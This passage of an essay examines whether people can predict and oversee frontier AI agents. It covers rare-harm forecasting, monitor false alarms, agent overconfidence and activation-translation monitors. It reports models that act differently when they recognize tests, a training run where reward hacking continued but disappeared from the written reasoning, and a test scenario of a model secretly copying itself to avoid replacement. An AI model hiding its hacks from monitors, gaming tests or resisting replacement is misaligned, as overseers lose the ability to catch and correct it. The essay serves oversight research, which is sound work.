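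People would probably need help combining the signals into a prediction. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, participants who had a classifier's true word weights still couldn't predict the sign of the total. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the right signals but turned them into poor probabilities. With only three or four terms, though, a person could score the dataset and use a calculator for the sum.

No one could predict some effects of fine-tuning just by reading the training data. Evans describes an experiment in which his team made a model prefer owls and then used it to write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, often came to prefer owls too, but the effect was strong only if both came from the same original model. The numbers would not look suspicious to a person, so a useful checklist for predicting the effects of fine-tuning would have to include where the data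 came from.

Other cases are understandable but still hard to predict. Evans's team fine-tuned a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were the 19th century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. This happened with only some models, and the team doesn't yet know why.

Researchers could use the benchmark's answered questions to test people without any new fine-tuning. One group could practice whole forecasts with feedback, as Vicki's trainees did, while another learned the base rates and practiced scoring datasets. A third group would get no training. All three would then make forecasts for the five stronger models, and researchers would compare their scores with the formula's 0.80.

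## Could human prediction help oversee frontier systems?

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, increasingly work as agents that run programs, send messages and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An overseer is anyone responsible for catching their harmful mistakes, such as an engineer who supervises an agent working on a company's code.

An overseer could use forecasts in three ways:

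- **Choosing what to test.** Nobody can try every situation before a release, so testers look where they expect trouble. They will miss a failure that none of them imagined, and the survey about insecure code suggests that even specialists have such blind spots.
- **Deciding what to delegate.** For this, failure prediction is enough.
- **Noticing surprises.** If the overseer has said in advance what the agent should do next, a departure from that forecast is a reason to look more closely.

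When an overseer is deciding whether to delegate a task, the agent's own estimate of its chances is unreliable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had agents estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. If such an agent answered 77% every time, its average log loss would be 1.20, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%.

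Agents' estimates before starting separated successes from failures better than their reviews of the finished work did, although the agents had less information at the start. Similarly, the people who read GPT-4's explanations became much more confident but hardly more accurate. The agents gave their best-calibrated estimates when the researchers told them to look for bugs.

### Long tasks and rare harms

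Suppose an overseer predicts each of an agent's steps with 95% accuracy, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of predicting all 50 steps of a task correctly is then 0.95⁵⁰, about 8%.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of foreseeing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

In practice, an overseer's mistakes probably cluster. An overseer who misunderstands the agent's plan for one task may mispredict most of its steps, then predict every step of the next task correctly. In the extreme case, all the mistakes fall in one task out of 20, and the overseer predicts every step of the other 19.

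Most wrong predictions also don't matter. For example, an agent might read two files in a different order than predicted and still produce the same result. But an overseer who is right 95% of the time will still be wrong 2.5 times in an average task, and has to work out which of those errors matter.

Rare harms cause a different problem. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a million actions, this gives:

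| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms are right, or about 0.2%. The same reviewer would score 92.5% on a balanced test. For half the alarms to be right, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless actions.

The reviewer is still useful if someone can check the alarms with little effort, because only a twentieth of the actions are left to examine. If a second reviewer with the same error rates looked only at the flagged actions, and made independent mistakes, 81 harmful actions and about 2,500 harmless ones would remain flagged, so about 3% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two people are likely to find the same harmless actions suspicious, so the real improvement would be smaller.

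Both calculations assume far more skill than people have shown in experiments. After 50 examples with feedback, people predicted Vicki's failures 76% of the time, and Vicki was much simpler than a frontier system and answered one question at a time.

### Estimating rare behavior from samples

Statistics can replace intuition for some of these forecasts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a model is to do something harmful among many thousands of queries after testing only a few hundred. The method relies on the randomness in a language model's answers. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still have a small chance of complying, and researchers can measure that chance before they see the model comply.

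The method has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries like the ones the model will receive.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the answer shows the harmful behavior, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular harmful one.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such a query is, then extend the line to a larger number of queries.

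On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query has a p of 1 in 10,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.18 and 3.89, so the forecast for p is about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2% among 100,000. Someone who noticed only that p had grown tenfold might have guessed 1% and 10%.

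The riskiest query isn't the whole danger, because small risks add up. The chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

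A factor of ten is a wide margin. If the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that later queries will resemble the test queries. The researchers did not test what happens when users change their requests or attackers adapt to the model.

An overseer must also name the behavior in advance and have a way to recognize it. The method therefore replaces a person's guess about how often a behavior will happen, but someone still has to guess which behaviors might happen. A tester who hadn't thought of asking a coding model about Nazis would have had no probabilities to extrapolate.

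### Are more capable models more coherent?

People might find frontier models easier to predict if the models' answers are consistent with each other. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number can account for a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They call this number a belief only in the sense that it helps predict what the model does.

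The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the researchers asked 16 separate questions. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

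Several decisions were the same problem in different words. One version told the model to act if the probability was above 20%. Another made a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that would win four points or lose one. Acting only when the probability is above 20% gives the best average result in all three.

If z is the belief for a case, the chance P that the model answers "yes" to a question is given by

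ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z)),

where a and b are fixed for each question. The researchers estimated a and b from other cases. They then worked out z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. The strongest models also stayed predictable when the setting or wording was new to the formula. Weaker models' decisions changed with the wording, and these models often required a higher probability to act when the question was about a bet.

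An overseer might be able to use this result without any software. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. If such a model states a 30% chance of kidney disease and has been instructed to test when the chance is above 20%, a person can expect it to order the test.

However, the overseer should ask in the same conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then state a probability. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had written before answering.

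An overseer needs more than this coherence. The researchers predicted some of a model's answers from its other answers to the same case, so the result doesn't show that anyone could predict the model's first answer to a case. A model can also be perfectly consistent with a bad estimate. All the decisions took a single step. A statistical program made the predictions, so nobody yet knows how well people would do.

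Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the opposite trend in his "hot mess theory of intelligence", arguing that more intelligent agents should behave less coherently because complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. The 2026 results count against this for one-step decisions but don't settle it for long tasks, where a model could assign consistent probabilities throughout and still drift from one aim to another.

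### Models that teach people about themselves

A capable model might also help people learn to predict it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, by Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes conversations in which the model gradually infers what the user knows and uses this to correct the user's understanding of the model. In the chess study, the grandmasters got AlphaZero's solutions but couldn't ask it questions. A model that teaches could identify which idea a player was missing and choose the next puzzle to address it.

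The proposal would also apply to model developers. Kim and colleagues imagine a second model trained on a project's whole history, including failed experiments and the developers' discussions. Its output could help developers see patterns they had overlooked and prepare for sudden changes in what the next model can do.

These examples are hypothetical, and the idea is hard to test because each conversation depends on the learner's replies, so lessons differ from person to person. Prediction tests would avoid part of this problem, because researchers could give everyone the same questions afterward.

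The larger difficulty for oversight is that the lesson depends on the model's cooperation. The paper says its approach may not work for a deceptive model and may suit high-stakes safety work less well than direct inspection. It suggests combining the two in "open-model surgery", where researchers change parts of the network while the model explains what has happened. To go unnoticed, a false explanation would then have to match what the researchers can see.

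### Knowing the result but not the moves

People may be unable to predict some of what a more capable system does. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this argument using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves, but they could still predict that it would usually win.

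In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this to riding to the airport with a friend who knows the city. The passenger can't predict the turns but can confidently predict the destination. One reader replied that this isn't strange, because with a thermostat we also know what temperature the room will be without knowing when the heating will switch on.

Forecasting the result requires knowing the goal. The passenger knows that the friend wants to reach the airport, and Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win. An overseer may not know what a language model is aiming for, especially after fine-tuning. The argument is therefore reassuring only if someone has already established the model's goal, which is what worries the overseer most.

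Surprises are also harder to interpret when a system is more capable than the person predicting it. Arbital describes a hypothetical program called RandomBlue that picks moves at random, with the same probabilities that a person would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The person's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both programs. But an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while an unlikely move from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the person missed.

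An unexpected step by a strong agent could be a clever solution, or it could be harmful. Stopping every surprising step will lose much of the benefit of using a stronger system, but an overseer who assumes that the agent knows best will miss the harmful ones.

The argument applies only to predicting exact moves in areas where the system is stronger, and Arbital makes an exception for simple, closed problems whose best solution people already know. An overseer often needs only a partial prediction, for example that the agent won't delete the backups. A person can make many such predictions without matching the agent's skill, just as an ordinary chess player can predict that Deep Blue won't give away its queen for nothing.

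Weaker systems can be unpredictable too. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI less competent than people overall may still look for kinds of solutions that they find hard to follow. The image classifiers in earlier experiments were no better than people at recognizing foxes or baseball games, but people still found many of their errors hard to foresee.

### When tests teach the wrong lesson

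People learn to predict a model from the behavior they see, and overseers see much of that behavior in tests. Some models can recognize that they are being tested and may then behave differently. If they do, practice with test results teaches overseers only how the model behaves in tests. Jones and colleagues' method would have the same problem because it extrapolates from test queries.

A test's format can make its results misleading even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticizes tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In one example, the model reads that a new version will replace it tomorrow and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in a real company would have to work out that it was being replaced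 from emails, files and chat messages, many of them irrelevant. It would also have to take a series of actions to copy itself, not just choose "yes" or "no".

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. If they are right, the overseer should practice on records of agents at work. Their argument also limits the case for optimism, because Smolin and Wilder asked models for single answers about cases presented as text, and findings about such answers may not apply to agents.

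### Shortcuts that disappear from the written reasoning

Overseers of reasoning models can often read what a model writes before it acts. This can help them predict its actions, since a model that writes about cheating on a test will probably cheat. But training can weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of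 hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An overseer who expected cheating only when it was mentioned in the reasoning would have missed about one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end.

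The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Reasoning can become less informative even without such a penalty. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

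This is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

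Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone:

activations → description → rebuilt activations

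Training rewards the pair for rebuilding activations close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the originals. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model was treating a situation as a test but hadn't written that it was one.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable to people. The two models could learn to use a phrase in a way that differs from what it means to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods, and found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

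### Do such tools train intuition or replace it?

A tool that monitors every action largely replaces human prediction, which makes sense because nobody can forecast a million actions. But it doesn't remove the problem of false alarms, since a program that wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions raises as many false alarms as a person with the same error rate.

Overseers could also use the same tool for practice. They would read what an agent has done so far, predict its next action, and then see both the action and a description of the activity behind it. Like the concept labels on the self-driving car's screen, the descriptions might help more than heatmaps did. But people's predictions might get worse again once the descriptions are removed, as they did in the mushroom experiment when people could no longer see the decision tree.

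To test whether a tool's descriptions teach people to predict an agent, researchers could train two groups on the same agent's work, give both feedback on every prediction, and show only one group the descriptions. Both groups would then make predictions without the tool. If the group with descriptions did better only while it could see them, the descriptions would have helped people predict the agent without teaching them to do it on their own.

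Cammarata is more hopeful about direct study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, without first translating them through another network. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and in the prediction tests on image networks, newer designs were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet. Even if he is right about single neurons, a person would still have to combine a great many of them to predict what a model will do.

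Replacement also has an advantage when developers release new models every few months. People have to relearn a system after an update and may not notice what has changed. A translation tool also has to be retrained for each model, but that takes computing time, and the developer can finish it before anyone relies on the new model.
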